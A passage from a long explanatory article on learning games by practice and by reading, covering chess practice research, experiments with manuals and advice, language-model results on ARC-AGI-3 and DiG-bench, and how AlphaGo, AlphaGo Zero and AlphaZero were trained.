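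The number of books also reflects general commitment to the game. In Buenos Aires, it correlated more strongly with hours of practice (.59) than with rating (.44). Once Gobet and Campitelli took practice, coaching and age into account, the number of books did not improve their prediction of a player's rating.

In the American reanalysis, however, the number of books a player owned still predicted rating after Burgoyne and colleagues had allowed for study, tournaments, lessons and starting age. It predicted rating about as strongly as hours of study did. Reading may help in a way that hours of study don't measure. But players can count their books more accurately than they can estimate how long they studied twenty years ago, so the number of books may simply be a better sign of past study. Burgoyne and colleagues also found that an hour of study did not go with a larger gain for players who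 owned more books.

Tournament play was a weak predictor after accounting for study and lessons, adding only 0.6 percentage points to the share of variance explained. Everyone in the survey had a tournament rating and had therefore played, so the result concerns only the extra hours some players had put in, and doesn't show that a player could become a master without playing. Many of the problems that players studied at home also came from their games.

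### The dispute over how much practice explains

Anders Ericsson argued for years with a group of psychologists around David Hambrick and Brooke Macnamara about how much of the variance in skill practice explains. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) starts from the undisputed points that chess players are not born experts and that training can improve them enormously. The argument is about why some people end up much better than others. Suppose every player improves with each hour, but the slowest learner needs eight times as many hours as the fastest. The slow learners might then have practised most and still be no stronger than the rest. A survey would find no correlation between hours and rating, even though every player needed those hours to reach their level.

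In 2014 Hambrick and several colleagues combined six studies of chess and found an average correlation of .49 between practice and skill, which means practice accounted for 24 per cent of the variance in skill. People report their past practice inaccurately, which weakens the correlation, so the researchers applied a standard correction that raised the figure to 34 per cent. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that the grandmasters in one of these studies had practised for between 832 and 24,284 hours. In the same year Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined 88 studies from several fields. After they corrected an error in their published figures, practice accounted for 24 per cent of the variance in performance in games, 23 per cent in music and 1 per cent in the professions.

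Ericsson objected that most of these studies had not measured deliberate practice. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, pointed out that Macnamara's group had counted nursing lectures, team training and watching sport on television as deliberate practice. Ericsson and Harwell kept only studies in which people practised alone to improve a particular skill and researchers measured performance objectively. In those studies, practice accounted for 29 per cent of the variance in performance, or 61 per cent after correction.

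Much of the gap between 34 and 61 per cent comes from the correction, which depends on how reliable people's recollections are assumed to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hambrick's group assumed 0.8, and Ericsson and Harwell assumed 0.6. Correcting for recollection alone means dividing the share of variance by this number. The 24 per cent for chess would become 30 per cent with the first value and 40 per cent with the second, before any correction for errors in the ratings.

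Hambrick and colleagues replied that Ericsson had changed his definition. In 2005 he had called the survey by Charness and colleagues "the most compelling and detailed evidence" that deliberate practice produces chess experts. He later excluded it, and Ericsson and Harwell classified solitary chess study as "purposeful practice" because players usually do it without a teacher. The 1993 article supports both definitions, since it describes deliberate practice broadly as activity designed to improve performance but also says that a teacher designs it. For chess the label makes little difference, because it doesn't change how many hours the players spent.

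Both sides have also misquoted the survey from Buenos Aires, each in its own favour. Hambrick and colleagues give .42 as the correlation between rating and all hours of practice, but that figure is for solitary practice. The correlation for all hours is .57, which explains 32 per cent of the variance in rating instead of 18. Ericsson and Harwell give 1,612 to 14,196 hours as the range of solitary practice that masters needed, but that is the range for practice with others. The solitary range was far wider, and the slowest player needed 22 times as many hours as the fastest.

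Ericsson and Harwell make a better point about what the hours contain. They describe a comparison of expert pianists in which the older group had practised alone for about 58,000 hours on average and the younger group for about 18,000, yet the older pianists played no better. Much of the older group's later practice had only maintained their skills. This may explain why some of the players with 25,000 hours never became masters. It explains less of the eightfold range in hours among the 34 who did, because Gobet and Campitelli stopped counting when each player reached 2200. Even so, some of the 34 may have spent years on casual chess before then.

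Even a figure of 61 per cent leaves more than a third of the variance for other causes, and the surveys suggest that starting age is one of them. In Buenos Aires, about one in four players who took up chess seriously by the age of twelve became international masters or grandmasters, compared with one in 55 of those who started later. Among players with equal hours, those who started earlier still tended to have higher ratings, and Burgoyne and colleagues found the same. Children may learn patterns more easily than adults, or early starters may have had informal lessons from their parents that they never reported.

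Intelligence may be another factor. *The Joint Influence of Intelligence and Practice on Skill Development Throughout the Life Span* (Vaci et al., 2019) followed chess players through their careers. Players who scored higher on intelligence tests gained more from the same amount of practice and reached a higher peak. This suggests that ability changes how much players gain from each hour of practice, in which case it makes little sense to credit fixed percentages of their skill to practice and talent.

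### What recalled hours can show

All the surveys of hours relied on memory. Researchers have checked such reports against diaries, but only for recent practice. In a study that Ericsson and Harwell cite, chess players kept diaries for three weeks spread over a year, and the correlation between the diaries and the players' estimates for that year was .60. Other researchers asked people twice about their past practice. The two sets of answers agreed well for the most recent five years but had no reliable relation for earlier years, which usually include a grandmaster's first decade of serious play.

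Errors of this kind weaken a correlation, but memory can also be biased. A strong player who can't remember how much she studied at fifteen may assume it was a lot, while a player who believes in his talent may underestimate how much he studied. Burgoyne and colleagues could not say which tendency is stronger. The surveys agree fairly well, with correlations between solitary practice and rating of .42 to .60 in samples from three continents. This agreement makes a chance result unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that players everywhere misremember in the same way.

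The surveys also reached only people who still played. If slow learners tend to quit, the players who accumulate thousands of hours are partly those who were good at chess to begin with, which would make practice look more effective than it is. One study of young Dutch players in a national training programme found that studying chess helped those who later dropped out as much as those who stayed. But these players were all among the best of their age, so the result may not apply to beginners who quit in their first year.

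A correlation between practice and skill also doesn't show which caused the other. Practice makes people better, but people who win enjoy practising more, and a survey taken at one time can't separate these effects. Following the same players over time gives better evidence, and *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) did this with more than 40,000 players.

### Why solitary study is a mixture

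Charness and colleagues counted more than reading as study alone, though their result is sometimes taken as evidence that serious players improve mainly through books. In an earlier survey, Charness and two colleagues had described study alone as serious analysis of positions using books, magazines, databases and postal chess. Postal chess is played against a real opponent, with days to think about each move. Players who work through a recorded game often cover the next move, choose their own and then compare it with the master's, so they are practising as well as reading.

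The feedback is weaker than the feedback from a game, since the master's move may be only one of several good ones. But it comes within seconds and concerns a single move, an advantage Samuel also found when he trained his program on master games.

Practice with others is just as mixed, because it includes lessons and joint analysis as well as games. In *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience*, Chang and Lane (2018) found that one exceptional young player, CS, had spent little time studying alone, which is evidence that solitary study isn't the only way to become strong.

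The questionnaires did not ask how players divided their hours of studying alone between reading and working out moves. Someone who read annotated games for 1,000 hours without choosing a move would have given the same answer as someone who spent 1,000 hours solving positions and checking the solutions.

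## Experiments on reading the instructions before playing, 2007 to 2026

Surveys of chess players can't separate the effects of reading from the effects of playing, because the players chose how to spend their hours. An experimenter can instead assign beginners to one activity or another and test them afterwards. These experiments last a few hours at most and use simple games or small parts of chess, so they show how people and programs begin to learn a game but not how they master it.

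### Watching, predicting and explaining a chess ending

In *The effect of self-explanation and prediction on the development of principled understanding*, De Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt (2007) taught part of chess to 45 psychology students who had never played. The students first spent about 20 minutes reading slides on how the king and rook move and what check, checkmate and stalemate mean. The experimenter then questioned them about positions on a board until they could answer correctly.

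The students next had to learn to win with a king and rook against a lone king. White can always force checkmate in this ending, but the rules don't include a method. One technique is to place the white king opposite the black king, with one square between them, and then check with the rook from the side. The white king guards the squares in front of the black king, so the black king must step back towards the edge of the board, where White can checkmate it.

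The students read no explanation of such techniques. Over two sessions, they all watched a strong chess program play out the same ten endings. The first group of 15 only watched. The second predicted each of White's moves before seeing it. The third predicted each move, said aloud why the program would play it, and explained the difference whenever the prediction was wrong. The experimenters gave the first two groups about 55 seconds per move, the average time the third group took. In a final session, each student played five new endings against the program.

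| Group | Moves that applied the right technique | Checkmates in five endings |
|---|---|---|
| Watched | 49% | 1.33 |
| Predicted | 48% | 0.87 |
| Predicted and explained | 62% | 3.00 |

The students who explained the moves won more than twice as many endings as either of the other groups. Those who only predicted the moves did slightly worse than those who only watched, but the difference could be due to chance. This is surprising, because players who guess the moves of a master game are doing much the same thing. The students who only predicted also got feedback within seconds, but they saw only the program's move, not the reason for it. Complete beginners may need to form an idea of why a move is good before such feedback can correct them.

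Within the third group, students who explained more also won more endings (a correlation of .56), although they may have been quicker learners. De Bruin's thesis, *Fostering expert learning strategies in novices*, includes a similar experiment in which 73 beginners learned to win with a queen instead of a rook. All of them explained their predictions. Students who had to pick at least two moves from each ending to study again did better in the test than those who could pick any number. Asking students to rate how well they had understood each move did not help.

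### A manual or a video before the first game

The Rotterdam students all read the same rules, so their results can't show how much a page of advice would have helped. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues varied what people read or watched before playing Frostbite, a 1980s video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. One group learned only which keys to use. Another read the original manual, which described the objects and the goal, and answered questions about it. A third watched a video, less than a minute and a half long, of a fairly good player. Each group had about 70 people, who then played for 15 minutes.

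| Preparation | Mean score in the first game |
|---|---|
| Keys only | 356 |
| Manual | 1,848 |
| Video | 1,144 |

Reading the manual or watching the video clearly helped players, about as much as five minutes of play. The manual helped more than the video, but the difference was small compared with the variation between players, so the experiment doesn't show that reading is better than watching. Tsividis and colleagues thought people probably weren't learning only by copying, since the manual helped them without containing any play to copy. They suggested that players used it to build a model of how the game works.

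Tsividis and colleagues reported later scores only for people who played without help, so we can't tell how long the advantage lasted. It may have been brief. Within 15 minutes, people without help reached the level of a professional game tester who had trained for two hours, both in Frostbite and in two of the three other games studied.

These players learned quickly partly because they already knew a lot. A reinforcement learning program scored lower after 46 hours of play than people did after a few minutes, but the program also had to learn to interpret the images on the screen. Blurring the pictures in Frostbite so that people could no longer recognise a bird, for example, did not significantly change their first scores. Knowledge of a more general kind seems to matter more. When other researchers altered a game so that some of players' usual assumptions about objects no longer held,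 the time people needed to finish it rose from 2 minutes to more than 20.

### Advice passed from player to player

Most advice about a game comes from players who are still learning it, unlike a manual, whose writer knows the game completely. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight for *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*. Each person played ten simple video games, with only two lives in each, and wrote a message about each one for the next person in the chain, who could keep, change or delete it before passing it on.

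The first players in the chains completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before. Later players also needed fewer key presses to finish a level. The typical message grew from two sentences to six. Sentences about how objects behave and what to do with them were associated with the best results for the next player, while admissions of ignorance gave no clear benefit. Players who did badly often still passed on the message, so the next player could recover.

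Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people from an earlier study who played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain and the average lone player reached the same highest level in about the same number of lives. The eighth player in a chain, with two lives, could therefore do roughly as well as a lone player who had already used 14, because the message preserved much of what the earlier players had learned. The comparison is imperfect because the lone players came from a different recruitment site and restarted from their last level, while each new player in a chain started from the first level.

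*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) used ten games of the same type, but assigned people at random to play with or without advice. Forty people played without advice, and another forty read a message from one of those earlier players. The median number of attempts needed was 4 without advice and 2.25 with it. Even without advice, the median player finished nine of the ten games, so advice mainly reduced the number of attempts.

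Reading advice helped most in games with obscure rules or several hidden dangers. In four of the games, players who had read warnings about the dangers died 37 to 67 per cent less often. Advice helped least in games that depended on quick reactions and precise control, which people have to practise for themselves. Anderson's theory of skill, in which practice turns a remembered rule into a fast response, would predict the same.

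Advice could also do harm, because a player who believes a false warning may never test it. About one message in nine contained a mistake. One player read a false warning that green blocks were dangerous and avoided them completely for the first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times in the same period.

### A program that read the manual of Civilization II

A program has to learn what a manual means as well as how to use it. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) built a program that played a free version of the strategy game Civilization II, in which players found cities, research technologies and fight wars. The manual advises players to build cities on plains or grassland beside a river. A program without the manual would have to discover this by building in many places.

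At each turn, the program simulated what might happen after possible actions and used the resulting scores to adjust a neural network that judged actions. To judge an action, the network chose the sentence of the manual that seemed most relevant, labelled each word in it as describing an action, a situation or neither, and used the labelled words in its judgement. Nobody showed the program which sentences were relevant or what they meant. If relying on a sentence led to better scores in the simulations, the network became more likely to use similar sentences in similar situations. It learned, for example, to link grassland with the words "city" and "build".

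Branavan and colleagues measured how often the program beat the game's built-in computer opponent. They had published higher figures in 2011, but later found that a fault in the game had made it crash more often when the program was losing, which had inflated the results. These are the corrected figures:

| Version | Won within 100 steps | Won in full games |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scoring, no manual | 17.3% | 24.8% |
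| Neural network, no manual | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Neural network, manual with its words shuffled | 40.3% | – |
| Neural network, real manual | 53.7% | 65.4% |

The researchers used a shuffled manual to test whether the larger network needed for reading could explain the improvement by itself. The shuffled manual contained the real manual's words in random order, and the program that used it had an equally large network. The win rate was 28 percentage points higher with the real manual than with no manual, and about half of that advantage remained with the shuffled one. The order of the words accounted for the other 13 points. The shuffled manual's vocabulary may still have helped a little, so this comparison may underestimate what reading contributed.

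The manual helped mainly at the beginning of the game. When Branavan and colleagues took it away after the first 50 steps, the program still won 53.3 per cent of games within 100 steps. The manual was written for first-time players and offered little advice about later stages. All versions of the program learned the same basic strategy of building an army quickly and overrunning the opponent's cities. The manual helped the program carry out this strategy better, but the program still learned by playing simulated games throughout.

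### Weighing advice against experience

Branavan's program learned to use the manual by trial and error. Colas and colleagues wrote a program that treats advice and experience as two kinds of evidence about the rules. It keeps 20 candidate sets of rules, each a small program that can simulate the game, and judges each one by a standard formula of probability:

P(rules | experience, advice) ∝ P(experience | rules) × P(advice | rules) × P(rules)

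The left side is how likely the rules are, given everything the program has seen and read. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the chance that these rules would produce what happened in the game. The second, which the program estimates with a language model, is the chance that someone who believed these rules would have written this message. The third is how plausible the rules were at the start, with simpler rules counting as more plausible.

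Suppose the program is considering two equally plausible sets of rules, one in which yellow blocks kill the player and one in which they are harmless. It then reads "avoid yellow", and the language model estimates that a player who believed the first set would be eight times as likely to write this as a player who believed the second. The odds that yellow kills are now 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89, before the program has touched a block. If it then touches a yellow block and survives, it drops the first set of rules, under which survival was very unlikely. If yellow blocks are harmless but the program avoids them, it keeps its mistaken belief.

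With advice from people, the program's median number of attempts fell from 2.5 to 1.25. It could also write advice by turning the rules it had inferred into a message, and this advice helped people at least as much as advice from other people. Human players also included tips such as taking time to look for safe patterns, or comparisons with film characters, which other people could use but the program mostly could not.

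### Games without instructions

To test how well someone can learn a game without reading about it, researchers usually withhold the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced 135 small games for this purpose. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and receives no explanation of the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, which start easy and later combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar pictures so that players could not rely on them.

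At the launch in March 2026, the foundation reported that humans could solve every game and that the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. The human result means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished all its levels on their first encounter. The foundation left out games that didn't meet this standard.

The AI figure is also not the share of games solved. It depends on how many actions the program needed compared with people:

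level score = (actions the median person needed / actions the program needed)²

If people need 10 actions and the program needs 20, it scores 25 per cent for the level. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for one third. A program that completes only the first three levels, as efficiently as people do, gets 40 per cent for the game. The formula gives little credit for winning by trial and error because it is meant to measure how quickly a player works out what is going on.

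Later in 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 per cent in one adapted to OpenAI's software.

The two setups use the same model but differ in what it can remember between moves. By default, a language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, and the software around it, called a harness, decides what to send back to it. The standard setup discards the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model has to put anything it will need later in its reply. The adapted setup keeps the private reasoning and shortens older material when the record gets too long.

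Memory made a large difference. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level of reasoning. The Decoder reported that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 per cent in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize defends the standard setup on the grounds that it treats all companies' models alike and that a truly general AI should cope with it. But people remember the reasons for their last move without writing them down, so the adapted setup is closer to the conditions people played under.

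In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The median includes only people who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than the median of everyone who tried.

### What a model learns during a game

A model playing a game in ARC-AGI-3 learns within the session because each new request includes a record of what has happened so far. Its weights do not change. It presses a key, sees what moves, writes down a rule and uses the rule to choose its next action. If the rule turns out to be wrong, the model can replace it. GPT-6 Astra's notes listed where things were, which control moved which part and what to do next, often in a shorthand the model had made up for that game. One plan was to lengthen one mechanism, shorten another and then shorten the first, each to an exact length.

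This is a form of practice in which the model, like Tessler's players, also produces something like an instruction text, but writes it for itself. What it learns disappears when the session ends, unless someone saves the notes and gives them to the model again. TD-Gammon, by contrast, kept what it learned from 1.5 million games in its weights.

The ability to work out rules quickly must have come from earlier training. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026), in *DiG-bench*, suggest that AI companies now train their models by reinforcement learning on so many tasks that many short new games resemble something the models have already met. The ARC Prize Foundation worried that a company could generate thousands of games similar to the foundation's and train on them, which would raise its model's score without making the model better at unfamiliar problems. The foundation therefore keeps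 most of its games private and made them different from the public ones, which makes such training less effective but does not rule it out.

Researchers also disagree about whether models scored badly at launch because they could not work out the rules or because they could not see the games properly. Battleday and colleagues converted five of the public games from pictures into short lines of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the foundation's private games, then completed every level of all five in about as many steps as people. The foundation had argued that seeing the games was not the problem. With a specially built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game but still scored 0 in another game.

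These results are consistent. The foundation showed that the model could read the grid well enough to win one game with the right help, while the results on the text versions suggest that having to read the grid still made play harder. Both tests used public games, which are easier than the private ones.

### Stating a fact about a game and acting on it

In 2024, Paglieri and colleagues released BALROG, a collection of games that includes NetHack, a dungeon adventure with many hidden rules. They found that language models could state correct facts about a game when asked and then fail to act on them while playing. Ryle described the same problem in his imaginary chess player, who could recite every maxim and still played badly.

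The experiment by Colas and colleagues tests this more directly. They also had a language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, play the games alone, with a scratch pad and prompts to reason step by step. It never completed more than one level of any game. When it received the same written advice as the human players, it did not improve significantly, and it typically finished the first level in only three of the ten games. A version of their own program that knew the true rules from the start, and planned its moves by simulating them, solved most games in its first life. The rules were therefore enough to win when a planner could use them, but the language model lacked a reliable way to turn the advice into a sequence of moves.

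More recent models have narrowed this gap. DiG-bench, which Battleday and colleagues published in August 2026, has 70 games in which the player sees a short string of characters and must discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many of the games include a separate area where players can experiment without using up their limited steps. For each game, at least one person won on the first attempt, though most of the players were people who enjoy puzzles, and some games took them more than an hour.

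Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the 70 games without the rules. Battleday and colleagues then gave it a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, with no advice on strategy, and it beat 69. It also almost stopped using the area for experiments. In the one game it still lost, it completed seven of eight levels, up from two without the rules.

The comparison with Llama is not exact, because the games also differed. DiG-bench avoids fast action and large maps, and its descriptions were complete and correct, whereas the human players' advice was sometimes vague or wrong. Part of the improvement may therefore be due to easier conditions rather than better models. But newer models also did better without the rules, which suggests that the models had improved. Claude Opus 5 discovered enough to beat 50 games, and Qwen 3.6 27B, the weakest model tested, beat one.

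Elaborate harnesses did no better than the basic one on the hardest DiG-bench games, whereas memory had a large effect in ARC-AGI-3. DiG-bench's basic harness already kept each model's reasoning between moves where the provider allowed it, so the elaborate harnesses had less to add.

Written rules help more when the rules are the hard part of the game, as in DiG-bench, where a paragraph of text added 51 wins. The rules are not the hard part of chess. De Bruin's students could answer every question about them within about 35 minutes, but those who then only watched the program play failed to win most of their endings. Language models also already know the rules of chess from their training text, so their results depend mainly on how well they choose among legal moves.

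## From human games to none: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, 2016 to 2018

TD-Gammon reached expert level at backgammon without expert games in the early 1990s, but programs that learned Go in a similar way stayed at weak amateur level. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 80. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that experts in computer games had thought grandmaster-level Go was at least ten years away.

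AlphaGo learned first from records of human games. DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules of Go alone, and AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

### How AlphaGo learned

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, began with imitation learning. They trained a neural network on about 29 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server, raising the probability it gave to the move the human had chosen in each position. After three weeks of training, this policy network picked the human's move in 57 per cent of positions it had not seen before, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier network. They also trained a much simpler policy, which matched the human only 24.2 per cent of the time but chose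 a move more than a thousand times faster.

The researchers then copied the slower policy and improved the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, picked at random so that it would not adapt to the habits of a single opponent. If it won a game, training made all its moves in that game slightly more likely, and if it lost, slightly less likely. After one day and 1.28 million games, it won more than 80 per cent of its games against the policy it had started from. Without searching, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations before each move. An earlier network trained only on human games had won 11 per cent against Pachi.

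AlphaGo also needed a value, an estimate of who was winning. Silver and colleagues first trained a network to predict the winner from positions in the KGS games, but it memorised the games, with an average squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same winner, so 29 million positions from 160,000 games contain far less information than 29 million positions from separate games would. The team therefore had the self-play policy finish 30 million separate games and took one position from each. A network trained on these positions had an error of 0.226 on them and 0.234 on new ones.

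During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations. Each simulation started from the current position and followed the tree downwards. At every step it took the move with the highest score, which was the average result of earlier simulations through that move plus a bonus. The bonus was larger for moves the policy rated as more probable, and it shrank as the search tried a move more often. When the simulation reached a new position, the value network evaluated it, and the crude policy quickly played the game to the end, as in a backgammon rollout. AlphaGo averaged the two results and added the average to the record of every move on the path. After all the simulations, it played the move that the search had tried most often.

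### The weaker policy guided the search better

The self-play policy easily beat the copying policy, but AlphaGo played better when the copying policy guided its search. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people choose among a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. If a policy puts nearly all its probability on one move and that move is a mistake, the search may take a long time to reach the right one. The team did not test this explanation separately.

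The value network, by contrast, worked better in AlphaGo when trained on games between copies of the self-play policy than between copies of the copying policy. This is less surprising, since the result of a game between stronger players is a better guide to who was winning.

The researchers also removed parts of AlphaGo and rated each version on a scale where Fan Hui scored 2,908. Each version ran on one machine with about five seconds a move.

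| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the main policy network | 2,077 |
| Main policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |

Without the value network, AlphaGo used nothing it had learned by self-play, only search and two policies trained to imitate people. This version was still 487 points above Crazy Stone, the strongest commercial program, which was rated 1,929. The value network added another 474 points, so self-play accounted for about half of the complete program's lead.

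The version that beat Lee Sedol had a value network trained on fast games that AlphaGo had played using its search. DeepMind repeated this process several times, so each improved program produced the games that trained the next one.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero extended this idea to the policy and used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced AlphaGo's separate networks with a single one that gives both a policy and a value, and dropped the rollouts. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are random.

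In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations, using the current network to suggest moves and judge positions. It then gives each move a probability based on how often the search tried it. These search probabilities are usually better than the network's own because the search has looked ahead. The program uses them to choose its move and plays on until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. It stores every position with its search probabilities and the winner. Training then adjusts the network so that its policy better matches the search probabilities and its value better matches the actual result. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, which produces better training examples.

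This is a form of distillation. Samuel's checkers program had similarly corrected its scores towards the result of a later search. AlphaGo Zero corrected its choice of moves as well.

The program also needed the variety that dice supply in backgammon. It picked the first 30 moves of each game at random, in proportion to the search probabilities, and added noise to the policy at the start of every search so that it might try any move. A new network replaced the old one as the source of training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 test games.

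The formula that training tries to make as small as possible is called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the result for the player to move (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it, so the term grows as the prediction gets further from the result. In the second, π(a) is the probability that the search gave to move a, p(a) is the probability that the network's policy gave it, and Σ means adding up over all moves. This term is large when the policy gives little probability to moves that the search favoured. The third term adds the squares of all the network's weights, θ, and multiplies the sum by a small constant, c. This discourages extreme weights and makes the network less likely to memorise its games.

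### One position with invented numbers

AlphaZero later used the same loss for chess, so the early queen attack from the first section can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose Black can only defend the e-pawn with the knight, defend it with the queen, or push the g-pawn and lose a rook, and the search has run 100 simulations. Each move's bonus is the policy's probability for that move times the square root of 100, divided by one more than the number of times the search has tried the move.

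| Move | Policy | Times tried | Average result | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.50 | 66 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Queen | 0.20 | 22 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| g-pawn | 0.30 | 12 | −0.60 | 0.23 | −0.37 |

The next simulation tries the knight move, which has the highest total. The pawn push has the largest bonus because the search has rarely tried it, but the lost rook keeps its average low.

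After 800 simulations, the search has tried the knight move 640 times, the queen move 144 times and the pawn push 16 times. The search probabilities are therefore 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. Black plays the knight move and goes on to win, so z is 1. The network had predicted 0.10.

The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. The second is −(0.80 × log 0.50 + 0.18 × log 0.20 + 0.02 × log 0.30), which is 0.87 with natural logarithms. Without the small third term, the loss is 1.68. If training changes the policy to 0.60 for the knight, 0.20 for the queen and 0.20 for the pawn, and the prediction to 0.15, the loss falls to 1.45. The second term cannot fall below 0.57 in this position, even if the policy matches the search probabilities exactly, because the search spread its probability over three moves.

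Black never pushed the g-pawn in this game, but the network still learned to propose that move less often, because the search gives it a separate judgement of each possible move in every position. AlphaGo's earlier self-play policy could not have learned this from the game, because it received only the result. Samuel had found the same advantage in learning from master games.

### What AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

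AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues played the two against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours for each side. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, while its opponent used 48.

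After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. It later found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer some that were new to them. But it was slow to learn ladders, chases that can run across the whole board, although these are among the first things people learn in Go. A beginner's book can explain a ladder in a paragraph. The 2016 version of AlphaGo had received the outcome of ladders as part of its input.

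The program still depended on its designers for the rules, including how to score a finished game, and for a network suited to a grid. Because a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected, they also made eight training examples from each position.

The 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out human games, because the two programs also had different networks. When Silver and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same self-play games, the newer type of layer added more than 600 rating points, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more.

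For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's design on KGS games for three days. Its loss was almost the same, except that the human's move replaced the search probabilities and predicting the winner counted for much less. Both networks were therefore learning to imitate, one copying people and the other its own search. The table compares them on professional games that neither had trained on.

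| Network | Training | Matched the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play | 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network | 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The copying network played better at first, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours. Both used search to choose their moves. The copying network remained better at predicting professional moves, so a network can become a stronger player while agreeing less with strong players. The measure Samuel used in the 1960s has this weakness. Silver and colleagues wrote that the copying network was also better at predicting who would win, but their figures, given in the table, show a smaller error for the self-play network.

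Copying had two disadvantages in this comparison. The KGS games came from amateurs, and there were far fewer of them than the 4.9 million self-play games. A network that copied only the best professionals might have played better, but it would have had even fewer games to learn from.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Master started by copying human games, then improved with the same self-play method and the same kind of network as AlphaGo Zero. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. After 40 days and 29 million games of training with a larger network, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. This showed that a program could reach that level without starting from human games. But Master also used hand-designed features and rollouts, so its defeat doesn't prove that the human games had held it back.

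### AlphaZero and the match with Stockfish

Go suits this kind of network unusually well because a pattern of stones works in much the same way anywhere on the board. Chess suits it less well, because a pawn's options depend on its row and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) generalized the method as AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero accounts for draws as well as wins and losses, does not rotate or reflect positions, and updates its network continuously instead of waiting for a new version to win a test match. It uses nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, with a separately trained network for each.

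AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, running 800 simulations for each move. It became stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours. Training was this fast in large part because 5,000 TPUs generated the games. AlphaZero also learned to play the most popular human openings without having seen them in any records.

AlphaZero won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the conditions in a statement to Chess.com, which Pineta copied to the Lichess forum in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. He said that each side had exactly one minute per move, although a great deal of work had gone into helping Stockfish decide when a position deserved more time. He added that the version used was a year old and ran with far more parallel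 search threads than anyone had properly tested. chess24 listed another complaint, that Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions it had already examined. The preprint gives the amount as one gigabyte, not the 32 megabytes that ChessBase later reported.

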